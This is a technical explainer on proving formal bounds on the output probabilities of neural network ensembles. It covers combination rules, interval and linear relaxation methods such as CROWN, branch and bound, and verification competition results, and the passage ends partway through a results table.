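# Formal bounds on the output probabilities of neural network ensembles

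## Ensemble predictions and the claims that can be proved about them

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one class from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which usually output a probability for each class instead of a single label. An ensemble is a group of networks, called its members, and a rule that combines their outputs into one prediction. A formal bound on an ensemble's output probabilities is a mathematical proof that they stay within stated limits for every input in some region, such as the set of all images that differ from a given photograph by no more than a tiny amount in each pixel.

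Such proofs matter most when someone acts on the probability as well as the label. Suppose a clinic lets software classify skin photographs on its own when its top probability exceeds 0.9, and sends the rest to a dermatologist. If an invisible change to a photograph can raise the probability of a wrong label from 0.6 to 0.95, the clinic will accept that label without a dermatologist's review. Testing can't rule this out, because even a small region around one photograph contains too many images to test.

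### From logits to averaged probabilities

Let $x$ be an input and $K$ the number of classes. The last layer of a network computes $K$ real numbers $z_1(x), \dots, z_K(x)$, the logits, which serve as scores for the classes. They can be negative, and they need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}} = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq k} e^{z_j-z_k}}.$$

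*Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses the right-hand form, which behaves better numerically. This form also makes it easy to see that $p_k$ rises with the class's own logit and falls with every other logit, and that only differences between logits matter, so adding 10 to every logit does not change the probabilities. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on $d = z_1 - z_2$, and $p_1 = 1/(1+e^{-d})$. A difference of 0 gives $p_1 = 0.5$, a difference of 2 gives 0.88, and a difference of 4.6 gives 0.99.

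Softmax outputs have the form of probabilities, but nothing in the formula makes them accurate. Networks tend to be overconfident, as Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, pointed out, and their remedy is now the standard one. Train $M$ networks on the same data (they recommend five as a default), start each from its own random weights, shuffle the data separately for each, and average the resulting probabilities:

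$$\bar p_k(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)}(x),$$

where $p_k^{(m)}(x)$ is the probability that member $m$ gives to class $k$. An older way to make members differ is to give each one a resampled copy of the training set. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made their results worse, perhaps because a resampled copy contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Random starting points and shuffling were enough. An ensemble of this kind is a deep ensemble.

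### Three ways to combine members

Averaging probabilities is one rule among several. A second rule averages the logits and applies softmax once, at the end:

$$q_k(x) = \frac{e^{\bar z_k(x)}}{\sum_{j} e^{\bar z_j(x)}}, \qquad \bar z_k(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} z_k^{(m)}(x).$$

Voting discards the probabilities altogether. Each member names its top class $\hat y^{(m)}(x)$, and the ensemble picks the class with the most votes, possibly with a weight $w_m$ for each member:

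$$v_k(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\,\mathbf{1}\!\left[\hat y^{(m)}(x) = k\right], \qquad \sum_m w_m = 1.$$

The terms vary between papers. *Soft voting robustness in neural network ensembles* (Kovács, Gunics and colleagues, 2025) uses "hard voting" for counting labels and "soft voting" for averaging probabilities, although its formal proofs sum logits instead.

These rules can disagree about the very same members. Take two classes and three members whose logit differences are 4.6, −1.5 and −1.5.

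| | Logit difference | Probability of class 1 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 4.6 | 0.990 | 1 |
| Member B | −1.5 | 0.182 | 2 |
| Member C | −1.5 | 0.182 | 2 |
| Average of logits | 0.533 | 0.630 | 1 |
| Average of probabilities | – | 0.452 | 2 |
| Vote | – | – | 2 |

The disagreement comes from member A. Softmax flattens at the extremes, so raising A's logit difference from 4.6 to 46 would move its probability from 0.990 to practically 1 and the averaged probability by about 0.003, but it would raise the averaged logit difference from 0.533 to 14.3. In general, one member can shift an averaged probability by at most $1/M$, but it can shift an averaged logit without limit. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) warn in *Ensemble everything everywhere* that an attacker can concentrate on one network, whose inflated logit then dominates the average.

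Voting gives the same class as probability averaging here, but not in general. If B and C were each −0.2, the averaged probability of class 1 would be 0.630, but the vote would still be two to one for class 2.

Softmax of averaged logits equals the geometric mean of the members' probabilities, rescaled to sum to one, so the two rules are an arithmetic mean and a geometric mean. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves that under either rule the log-probability of the true class is at least the average of the members' log-probabilities at every data point. In the example, if class 1 is true, the members' average corresponds to a probability of 0.321, which both 0.452 and 0.630 exceed. The guarantee holds for every power mean between the geometric and the arithmetic, and fails for every power mean outside that range. The paper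 also compares the two rules, and which one is better seems to depend on the data.

Their experiments used ensembles of ten networks. The best power (0 gives the geometric mean, 1 the arithmetic mean) was between 0.3 and 0.5 on images of skin lesions, between 0.6 and 1 on film reviews, and around 1.4 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Neither standard rule was better on every data set. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) reports that logit averaging won at every ensemble size from two to eight on CREMA-D, a data set of acted emotions in sound and video. Some members of those ensembles receive only sound and others only video. Part of the difference was due to scale, since calibrating each kind of network before averaging probabilities closed some of the gap.

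A common way to reduce overconfidence is to divide all of a network's logits by a constant, the temperature. This can't change a single network's label, since the order of the logits stays the same. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) notes that it can change the label of an ensemble that averages probabilities, even when every member gets the same temperature. Dividing the logit differences above by 2 gives 2.3, −0.75 and −0.75. No member changes its label, but the averaged probability of class 1 rises from 0.452 to 0.517, so the ensemble switches to class 1. A proof about the ensemble before calibration therefore doesn't apply to the calibrated ensemble, and a proof about averaged logits doesn't apply to a deployed system that averages probabilities.

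Averaged logits are easier to handle in proofs than averaged probabilities. Averaging is a linear operation, so an ensemble that averages logits is one wide network with a linear last layer, and existing tools apply to it directly. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes several earlier certified ensembles that average logits. Averaging probabilities puts $M$ separate softmax functions between the logits and the final answer, and a proof has to account for all of them.

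### Input regions and sound bounds

A claim about robustness needs a precise set of inputs to range over. The usual input region is the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around a given input $x_0$:

$$\mathcal{B}_\varepsilon(x_0) = \{x : \lVert x - x_0\rVert \le \varepsilon\}.$$

The norm determines which inputs count as "near". Work on images mostly uses the maximum norm, under which each pixel may change independently by up to $\varepsilon$. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a typical radius is 8/255, which is eight brightness levels in an 8-bit image.

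Now let $g(x)$ be whatever quantity is of interest, for instance the averaged probability of class 3. A number $L$ is a sound lower bound on $g$ if

$$L \le g(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{B}_\varepsilon(x_0),$$

and a sound upper bound reverses the inequality. The best possible lower bound is the true minimum of $g$ over the region. The distance between $L$ and that minimum is the slack. Zero is always a sound lower bound on a probability and one is always a sound upper bound, so soundness alone is cheap. The work lies in getting the slack down.

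The minimum is hard to compute exactly. For networks built from ReLU units (which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero), deciding whether any input in the region changes the label is NP-complete, so every known exact method can become impractically slow as the network grows. As *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes, some verification tools therefore approximate the bounds, while others search exhaustively, which takes much more computation.

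Approximate tools err in only one direction. Mangal and colleagues define a certifier as sound if the label is constant throughout the region whenever the certifier answers "yes". A "no" may mean that the label can change or only that the bound was too loose, so a failed certificate is not evidence that the input is dangerous.

A sound proof also doesn't show that the ensemble's prediction is correct. If an ensemble assigns probability 0.97 to "benign" for an image of a malignant lesion, there may be a sound proof that this probability stays above 0.95 for every nearby image. Benchmarks therefore report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified.

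### What one may want to prove

The most basic claim is that one class's averaged probability stays within an interval, $L \le \bar p_k(x) \le U$, for every input $x$ in the region. If $U = 0.88$, no change within the region will push that probability over the clinic's 0.9 threshold.

Often the question is whether the label can change. Let $j$ be the predicted class. The label is fixed if the probability margin

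$$\bar p_j(x) - \bar p_k(x)$$

stays positive for every other class $k$ and every $x$ in the region. A lower bound above 0.5 on $\bar p_j$ would be enough, and with two classes it is also necessary (ties aside). With more classes, separate intervals can miss a claim that is true. Imagine that class A ranges from 0.40 to 0.54 and class B from 0.30 to 0.44. The intervals overlap, so they leave the label in doubt. But if A and B rise and fall together while a third class takes up the difference, A can lead B by 0.10 at every input. Only a bound on the margin itself would reveal this.

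Votes need a different argument because a vote has no margin in the probabilities. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the simplest version. If an ensemble has an odd number of members, and more than half of them predict the same label and keep that prediction throughout the region, the vote can't change either. Mangal and colleagues have a weighted version that also covers weaker majorities. Their ensemble certifies the winning class when the certified members that predict it have more weight than all uncertified members combined with the certified members that predict any single rival class. This condition is sufficient because only uncertified members can switch, and in the worst case they all switch to the same rival.

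A certificate that the majority vote is constant over a region does not guarantee that averaging the probabilities gives a constant label. Suppose there are two classes and three members. Two members give class 2 a probability of 0.55 everywhere in the region, while the third's probability for class 1 ranges from 0.10 to 0.99. The vote stays at class 2 throughout, but the averaged probability of class 1 ranges from 0.33 to 0.63, so the label changes from class 2 to class 1. Unanimity is sufficient, because if every member ranks class $j$ first at every input in the region, so does their average.

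For unfamiliar inputs, the worry is usually confidence itself. A network that has only seen handwritten digits should not be 99% sure about a photograph of a shoe. The corresponding claim is a cap,

$$\max_k \bar p_k(x) \le c,$$

for every input near the shoe. Wei and colleagues point to work by Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, who derived an upper bound of this kind for single networks and trained detectors of unfamiliar inputs with it. Averaging tends to help with caps, since members that disagree pull the top probability down. In the three-member example the individual confidences are 0.990, 0.818 and 0.818, with a mean of 0.875. The ensemble's own confidence is only 0.548.

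The last kind of claim puts a limit on a scoring rule, a number that grades a whole set of probabilities once the true class $y$ is known. There are two common ones, and for both lower is better. The negative log-likelihood is $-\log \bar p_y$. It is zero for a fully confident correct answer and grows without limit as the probability of the true class approaches zero. The Brier score is the squared distance from the ideal answer:

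$$\mathrm{Brier} = (1-\bar p_y)^2 + \sum_{k\neq y} \bar p_k^{\,2}.$$

The negative log-likelihood and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. If class 1 is correct in the running example, the averaged prediction of 0.452 has a negative log-likelihood of 0.795 and a Brier score of 0.601. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues divide the Brier score by $K$, which would make it 0.301, so Brier scores from different papers may need rescaling. The claim to prove is that the score stays below some limit for every input in the region. Wei and colleagues formulated an optimisation programme that bounds both scores this way.

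### Which claims are linear

A quantity is linear in the members' probabilities if it is a weighted sum of them, possibly plus a constant. A single averaged probability is linear, and so is a margin. Most of the other claims reduce to linear ones. A cap on confidence is equivalent to $K$ linear caps, one per class. The negative log-likelihood is nonlinear, but it depends only on $\bar p_y$ and falls as $\bar p_y$ rises, so keeping it at or below 0.5 is the same as keeping $\bar p_y$ at or above $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.607$. The exception is the Brier score, which contains the squares of all $K$ probabilities, and no single linear claim is equivalent to a limit on it.

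Linearity helps because linear quantities pass straight through the average. For any coefficients $c_k$,

$$\sum_k c_k\,\bar p_k(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big(\sum_k c_k\,p_k^{(m)}(x)\Big).$$

If each of the $M$ members has a lower bound on its inner sum, the average of these bounds is a sound lower bound for the ensemble, regardless of the members' architectures or the methods used to compute the bounds.

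Linear quantities are also easier to bound computationally. Many verification tools replace a network with a simpler convex set that contains all of its possible outputs, then search that set for the worst point. Finding the largest or smallest value of a linear quantity over this set is a convex problem, so any local optimum is global. Maximizing a convex function like the Brier score is much harder, because the maximum sits at an extreme point of the set and the number of extreme points can grow exponentially.

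Convexity also helps with upper bounds. The confidence, the negative log-likelihood and the Brier score are all convex functions of the probabilities, so their value at the average of the members' probabilities is at most the average of the members' values. Averaging upper bounds on the members' scores therefore gives a valid upper bound for the ensemble. This bound can be loose, even with no perturbation. At the single input of the running example, the members' Brier scores average 0.891, while the ensemble's Brier score is 0.601.

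### Why a failed attack proves nothing

An attack is a search for a bad input in the region, usually by following the gradient of the network's output with respect to the input. Attacks and sound bounds approach the true minimum from opposite sides. If an attack turns up an input $x'$, then

$$L \;\le\; \min_{x\in\mathcal{B}_\varepsilon(x_0)} g(x) \;\le\; g(x').$$

Suppose a proof shows that the averaged probability of the correct class is at least 0.28, and an attack finds an input where it is 0.31. The true minimum lies between the two, so the proven bound is at most 0.03 too low. Without the proof, we would know only that the minimum is at most 0.31. It could be 0.30, or 0.02 at an input the attack never reached.

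This has gone wrong in practice with an ensemble. Fort and Lakshminarayanan built a classifier that takes several blurred and noisy copies of an image as input at once and combines predictions from intermediate layers of one network, using a rule that ignores outlying scores. They reported that it correctly classified about 72% of CIFAR-10 images (small photographs in ten classes) and 48% of CIFAR-100 images under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, at a radius of 8/255.

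In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence from its released code and reran AutoAttack on 100 test images per data set. Accuracy under attack was 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100; the larger models behind the 72% were not public. Zhang and colleagues then designed attacks for this defence. On CIFAR-10, a plain gradient attack with 500 steps reduced accuracy to 54%. They next attacked a copy of the model that used a simple mean instead of the unusual combination rule, and transferred the resulting images to the real model, which reduced accuracy to 33%. Averaging gradients over the defence's random noise, taking more steps and changing the loss function reduced it to 11%. The final figure on CIFAR-100 was 14%. AutoAttack had missed these inputs because the defence's randomness and combination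 rule made the gradients unreliable for finding them.

By contrast, anyone can check a successful attack by measuring how far the input has moved and running the classifier on it. Evaluators still need to run this check. An earlier version of the same evaluation had a bug that allowed perturbations ten times larger than the permitted radius, and the corrected version used a separate script to test the saved images.

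### Credal intervals are a different thing

One line of research produces lower and upper probabilities for each class that look just like formal bounds. These are credal methods, named after the credal set, a convex set of probability distributions that stands for what a model doesn't know. The simplest is the credal wrapper. As *probly* (2026) sets it out, one trains an ordinary ensemble and, for a given input, reports the smallest and largest probability that any member assigns to each class:

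$$\Big[\min_m p_k^{(m)}(x),\; \max_m p_k^{(m)}(x)\Big].$$

In the running example, the credal interval for class 1 is [0.182, 0.990], which is wide because the members disagree at the input $x$. A sound bound instead covers the output of the fixed ensemble as the input varies. With $\varepsilon = 0$ the input cannot vary, so the tightest sound interval for the averaged probability is the single point 0.452, however much the members disagree. If all the members were identical, the credal interval would be a single point at every input, even though their shared probability might range from 0.1 to 0.9 within a small region.

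More elaborate credal methods construct the intervals differently, but the intervals still range over models. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) takes the interval over all models that count as plausible given the training data. Changing the threshold for plausibility can widen the interval from a single prediction to the entire range of possible probabilities. Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, train each member for a different degree of mismatch between the training data and future data, and take the minimum and maximum over members as before.

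Intervals that a network outputs directly are the easiest to confuse with proved bounds. In *Credal Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification*, Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues give each network two output units per class, one for the midpoint of an interval and one for its half-width, and average the resulting intervals over the ensemble. The training loss encourages an optimistic upper probability and trains the lower probability on the hardest examples in each batch. With ensembles of five trained on CIFAR-10, the interval widths separated familiar images from pictures of house numbers better than an ordinary deep ensemble did (96.6 against 89.6, where 100 is perfect separation). But these limits are learned, and an attacker can manipulate them like any other output. The paper leaves to future work even a statistical guarantee that the intervals cover the truth at a stated rate. Finding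 how far a credal interval can move when the input changes slightly would require proving sound bounds on its two endpoints.

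## Bounding the logits of each member

Most of the difficulty in bounding a member's probabilities lies in the network that computes its logits, because softmax is a short, fixed formula. That network is a chain of layers. An affine layer, such as a convolution, multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a constant vector $b$. An activation function, usually ReLU, then acts on each entry of the result separately. Each layer is easy to analyse alone, so one can start from the input region and bound each layer's outputs using the previous layer's bounds.

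### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest method stores a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$ for every number in the network. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, take an affine layer in terms of each interval's centre $\mu$ and radius $r$:

$$\mu = \frac{u+l}{2}, \qquad r = \frac{u-l}{2}, \qquad \mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r.$$

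The new limits are $\mu' - r'$ and $\mu' + r'$. Here $|W|$ is the matrix $W$ with each entry replaced by its absolute value. The signs don't affect the radius because each input can move equally far in either direction, and the worst case moves each one to the end that pushes the output further out. ReLU never decreases, so it maps $[l, u]$ to $[\max(0,l), \max(0,u)]$.

A toy network from Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, is small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of two ReLUs each, and one output $g$:

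$$y_1 = 2x_1 + x_2, \qquad y_2 = -3x_1 + 4x_2,$$
$$y_3 = 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(y_1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(y_2), \qquad y_4 = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(y_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(y_2),$$
$$g = -2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(y_3) + \mathrm{ReLU}(y_4).$$

The input region is everything within distance 2 of $(0, 1)$ in the maximum norm, so $x_1$ runs from −2 to 2 and $x_2$ from −1 to 3. The output intervals of the first affine layer have centres 1 and 4 and radii 6 and 14, so $y_1$ lies in $[-5, 7]$ and $y_2$ in $[-10, 18]$. ReLU cuts these to $[0, 7]$ and $[0, 18]$. After the next layer, $y_3$ lies in $[-36, 28]$ and $y_4$ in $[0, 32]$, and the output lies in $[-56, 32]$.

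Marzari and colleagues also used an exhaustive solver to compute the exact range, $[-33, 18.89]$. The slack comes from treating $y_3$ and $y_4$ as independent. An output of $-56$ needs $y_3 = 28$ and $y_4 = 0$ at once, but $y_3$ can only reach 28 if $\mathrm{ReLU}(y_1) = 7$, and then $y_4$ is at least 14. This kind of error accumulates with every layer.

Computing interval bounds takes only about as much computation as running the network twice. Gowal and colleagues used this speed to compute the bounds at every training step and penalise the network when they were poor. The bounds on the resulting networks had little slack. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, interval bounds alone guaranteed that an attacker could cause errors on at most 68.44% of test images, and a far slower exhaustive solver only lowered this to 67.96%. At 2/255 the solver made more difference, lowering the bound from 55.88%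 to 49.98%. The members of an ordinary deep ensemble are not trained this way, and interval bounds on them are usually too loose to be of much use.

### Linear relaxation

A better method replaces the two numbers for each unit with two linear functions. Zhang, Weng and colleagues call their version CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). DeepPoly (2019) works in much the same way.

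Take a ReLU whose input $y$ lies between $l$ and $u$. If $l \ge 0$, the ReLU just returns $y$. If $u \le 0$, it returns zero. Both cases are already linear, so they need no approximation. If $l < 0 < u$, the ReLU is unstable, and two lines enclose it:

$$\alpha y \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(y) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(y - l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the interval. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 is sound. CROWN sets $\alpha = 1$ if $u \ge |l|$ and $\alpha = 0$ otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gave both lines the same slope. Without that restriction, Zhang and colleagues certified radii up to 26% larger. For smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, they use tangents and chords, which takes about 20% more computing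 time.

The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ for $x$ in $[-1, 1]$ shows how linear relaxation can give tighter bounds than interval propagation. The function equals $|x|$, so its exact range is $[0, 1]$. Interval propagation puts each term in $[0, 1]$ and the sum in $[0, 2]$, although reaching 2 would require $x$ to be 1 and −1 at the same time. With linear relaxation, the upper lines are $(x+1)/2$ and $(1-x)/2$, which add up to 1. Both lower lines have slope 1 under CROWN's rule, so they are $x$ and $-x$, which add up to 0. This gives the exact range, $[0, 1]$, because $x$ is still a variable when the terms are added, so its coefficients cancel before the worst case is computed. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verified SHAP*, which uses such bounds to compute how much each input feature contributes to a prediction, that linear bounds add no error on compositions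 of linear functions.

### Back-substitution and the dual norm

CROWN carries the lines through the layers of a deep network backwards, from the output to the input. The output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's ReLUs. To get a lower bound, CROWN replaces each ReLU that has a positive weight with its lower line and each ReLU that has a negative weight with its upper line, since multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality. The result is a linear function of $y$-values, each of which is a weighted sum of ReLUs one layer further back. CROWN substitutes those sums, collects the coefficients, and repeats the process until only the inputs are left.

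For the toy network, start from $g = -2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(y_3) + \mathrm{ReLU}(y_4)$ and take the limits on hidden units from the interval calculation above. Since $y_4$ is never negative, its ReLU drops out. $\mathrm{ReLU}(y_3)$ has a negative weight, so it gets its upper line, $0.4375\,y_3 + 15.75$. After substituting for $y_3$ and $y_4$ and collecting terms,

$$g \;\ge\; -1.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(y_1) + 2.75\,\mathrm{ReLU}(y_2) - 31.5.$$

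Now $\mathrm{ReLU}(y_1)$ needs its upper line, $\tfrac{7}{12}(y_1 + 5)$. $\mathrm{ReLU}(y_2)$ needs a lower line, and the simplest choice is $\alpha = 0$, which removes the term. This leaves

$$g \;\ge\; -1.75\,x_1 - 0.875\,x_2 - 35.875 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the region.}$$

The final step is to minimise a linear function $a\cdot x + c$ over the region, which has a closed formula. Write $x = x_0 + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the perturbation. Only $a\cdot\Delta$ varies, and

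$$\min_{\lVert\Delta\rVert_p \le \varepsilon} a\cdot\Delta = -\varepsilon\,\lVert a\rVert_q, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1.$$

The norm with index $q$ is the dual of the norm that defines the region. For the maximum norm ($p = \infty$), the dual has $q = 1$, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, because the worst perturbation moves every input by the full $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its coefficient. The Euclidean norm ($p = 2$) is its own dual. If $p = 1$, the absolute changes may sum to at most $\varepsilon$. Then $q = \infty$, and the worst perturbation changes only the input whose coefficient is largest in absolute value. With $a = (3, -4)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the minima for $p = \infty$, 2 and 1 are −0.7, −0.5 and −0.4.

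In the toy network, the linear function equals −36.75 at the centre $(0, 1)$, and the absolute values of its coefficients add up to 2.625. With $\varepsilon = 2$, the lower bound is $-36.75 - 5.25 = -42$. This is 14 above the interval bound of −56 and 9 below the exact minimum of −33.

The lines for an unstable ReLU depend on the limits $l$ and $u$ on its input, so every hidden unit needs these limits before back-substitution can begin. Propagating intervals through the network gives them with little computation. CROWN gets tighter ones by treating each hidden unit as an output and running back-substitution from it. For a network of $m$ layers with $n$ units each, this takes on the order of $m^2 n^3$ operations. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues needed about 17 seconds per image on one processor core to find a certified radius for a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with 1,024 units per layer. These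 methods assume exact arithmetic, and George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) warn in *TorchLean* that rounding in the deployed network can invalidate such guarantees.

### Why to bound differences of logits

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A logit box, which bounds each logit separately, can give loose bounds on those differences even if every limit in it is exact.

Take the two hidden units of the earlier example, $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and let the logits be

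$$z_1 = 2h_1 + 2h_2 + 0.5, \qquad z_2 = h_1 + h_2.$$

The exact ranges are $[0.5, 2.5]$ for $z_1$ and $[0, 1]$ for $z_2$. Class 2 can never overtake class 1, because the difference $z_1 - z_2$ equals $h_1 + h_2 + 0.5$, which is always at least 0.5. The ranges alone are not enough to prove this, since the best lower bound they give on the difference is $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$.

The remedy is to subtract one of the two rows of weights in the last layer from the other and treat the difference as the network's output, which adds almost no computation. Zhang and colleagues recommend this for CROWN. Gowal and colleagues do the same with intervals and found a small but consistent improvement in their trained networks. In the example, even plain intervals give the exact answer once the rows are merged, since $h_1$ and $h_2$ are never negative. Bounding one class's probability requires the $K-1$ differences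 that involve that class, which is 9 for CIFAR-10 and 99 for CIFAR-100. A graphics processor can handle these in one batch because they share all the hidden layers.

It is also useful to keep the linear functions, not only the final numbers. In the toy network, −42 is the minimum of $-1.75\,x_1 - 0.875\,x_2 - 35.875$, reached at the corner $(2, 3)$. If we later care only about inputs with $x_1 \le 0$, we can minimise the same function over that smaller region and get −38.5 without analysing the network again. More importantly, linear functions of the same input can be added together, with the cancellation seen above, which makes it possible to analyse several members together. This cancellation is lost if we keep only the numbers. Storage is rarely a problem. A CIFAR image has 3,072 input values, so each bound on a difference takes 3,072 coefficients and a constant.

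### Optimised slopes

The lower slope $\alpha$ of an unstable ReLU can be chosen freely, and a fixed rule for setting it can give a loose bound. In the toy network, $y_2$ ranges from −10 to 18, so CROWN's area rule sets the slope for $\mathrm{ReLU}(y_2)$ to 1, where the calculation above used 0. With the same limits on the hidden units, slope 1 gives a lower bound of −66, which is worse than the interval bound. This happens because the area rule treats each ReLU separately, and here the line $y_2$ adds large coefficients on both inputs that no other term cancels. The best slope is about 0.08, which gives −40.7.

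α-CROWN finds good slopes by gradient ascent. It treats every lower slope as a variable and adjusts all of them to raise the final bound. Since any slope between 0 and 1 is sound, one can stop the optimisation at any time and still have a valid bound. The limits on hidden units improve too, as each of them comes from a relaxation with slopes of its own. For $y_3$, optimised slopes reduce the upper limit from 28 to 24.5. With this tighter limit the output's lower bound rises to −36.75.

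Each gradient step needs a new back-substitution and its gradient, so twenty steps take more computation than twenty runs of plain CROWN. Even the best slopes leave a gap to −33 here, because a pair of straight lines cannot exactly match a ReLU across its kink.

### Branch and bound

To close the rest of the gap, verifiers split the problem into cases. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang et al., 2026) describes the standard procedure. The verifier first computes a bound for the whole problem. If that bound doesn't prove the claim, the verifier picks an unstable ReLU and creates two subproblems, one in which the ReLU's input is at least zero and one in which it is negative. That ReLU is linear in each subproblem, so it needs no relaxation. The verifier then bounds both subproblems and keeps splitting wherever the bound is still too weak, until it has proved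 the claim for every subproblem or found an actual counterexample.

Splitting the toy network on $y_2$ shows the effect. Where $y_2 < 0$, its ReLU is zero and the network reduces to $-6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(y_1)$. The condition $y_2 < 0$ means that $4x_2 < 3x_1$, which keeps $y_1$ below 5.5, so the output cannot fall below −33. In the other half, splitting on $y_3$ and then on $y_1$ also gives −33, which is the exact minimum. The calculation must use the condition that defines each case. Without $4x_2 < 3x_1$, $y_1$ could reach 7 and the bound would return to −42. Linear programming solvers can handle such conditions but are slow. A faster method, β-CROWN, builds them into back-substitution, which then runs on many subproblems at once on a graphics processor.

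With enough splits, the method settles any claim about a ReLU network (up to rounding), but the number of subproblems can double with each ReLU. A network with 50 unstable ReLUs has up to $2^{50}$ subproblems, about $10^{15}$. In practice, most branches end early. For five networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, Ren and colleagues report search trees of 163 to 2,535 subproblems. They also found that the bound nearly always improves on the way down a branch, so a verifier can split several ReLUs at once and search for the depth at which the proof first succeeds. This reduced average running time by 17–30% on 500 problems.

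For networks with only a few inputs, it often works better to split the input region itself. Either way, the search can be stopped early, because the lowest bound among the current subproblems is sound for the whole region. This bound tends to rise as the search continues.

### What verifiers can handle now

The best evidence on current tools comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition that runs every tool on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) records eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. The July 2026 edition had eleven teams and 24 sets. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines optimised slopes with branch and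 bound, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent, settled 3,108.

The results of α,β-CROWN on five of the sets give an idea of the range:

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
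| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| VGG16, full-size photographs | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

In 2017, some properties of the collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs and 300 ReLUs, took days to check. α,β-CROWN now often needs about two seconds.

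The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, and α,β-CROWN proved every claim about it, but some of those claims allow a change to only a single pixel. The transformers are some 2,000 times smaller and much harder, even at a radius of just 1/255. They contain softmax functions and products of variables inside the network, which are more difficult to relax than ReLUs. (Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. But the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this set, had filtered out nearly all cases where an attack succeeds. The set would therefore not expose a tool that wrongly answers "proved", and ACT's figure deserves caution.)

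The entrant SuperSimple shows how much can be proved without branching. It runs an attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, with no splitting. In the main track it found 544 proofs, against 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. This comparison is a little unfair to SuperSimple, because three of the image sets leave out whatever plain CROWN can prove. On the collision-avoidance networks, which have no such filter, SuperSimple proved 54 claims and α,β-CROWN proved 139. On networks that classify malware, with up to 1.5 million parameters, SuperSimple proved 120 and α,β-CROWN proved 121. So for some members of an ensemble, a single relaxation will do nearly as well as a long search.

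A more systematic test used six convolutional networks produced by certified training, which trains networks to be easy to verify. The contributor of this set first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a 1,000-second limit for each.

| Images and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided at 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
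| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
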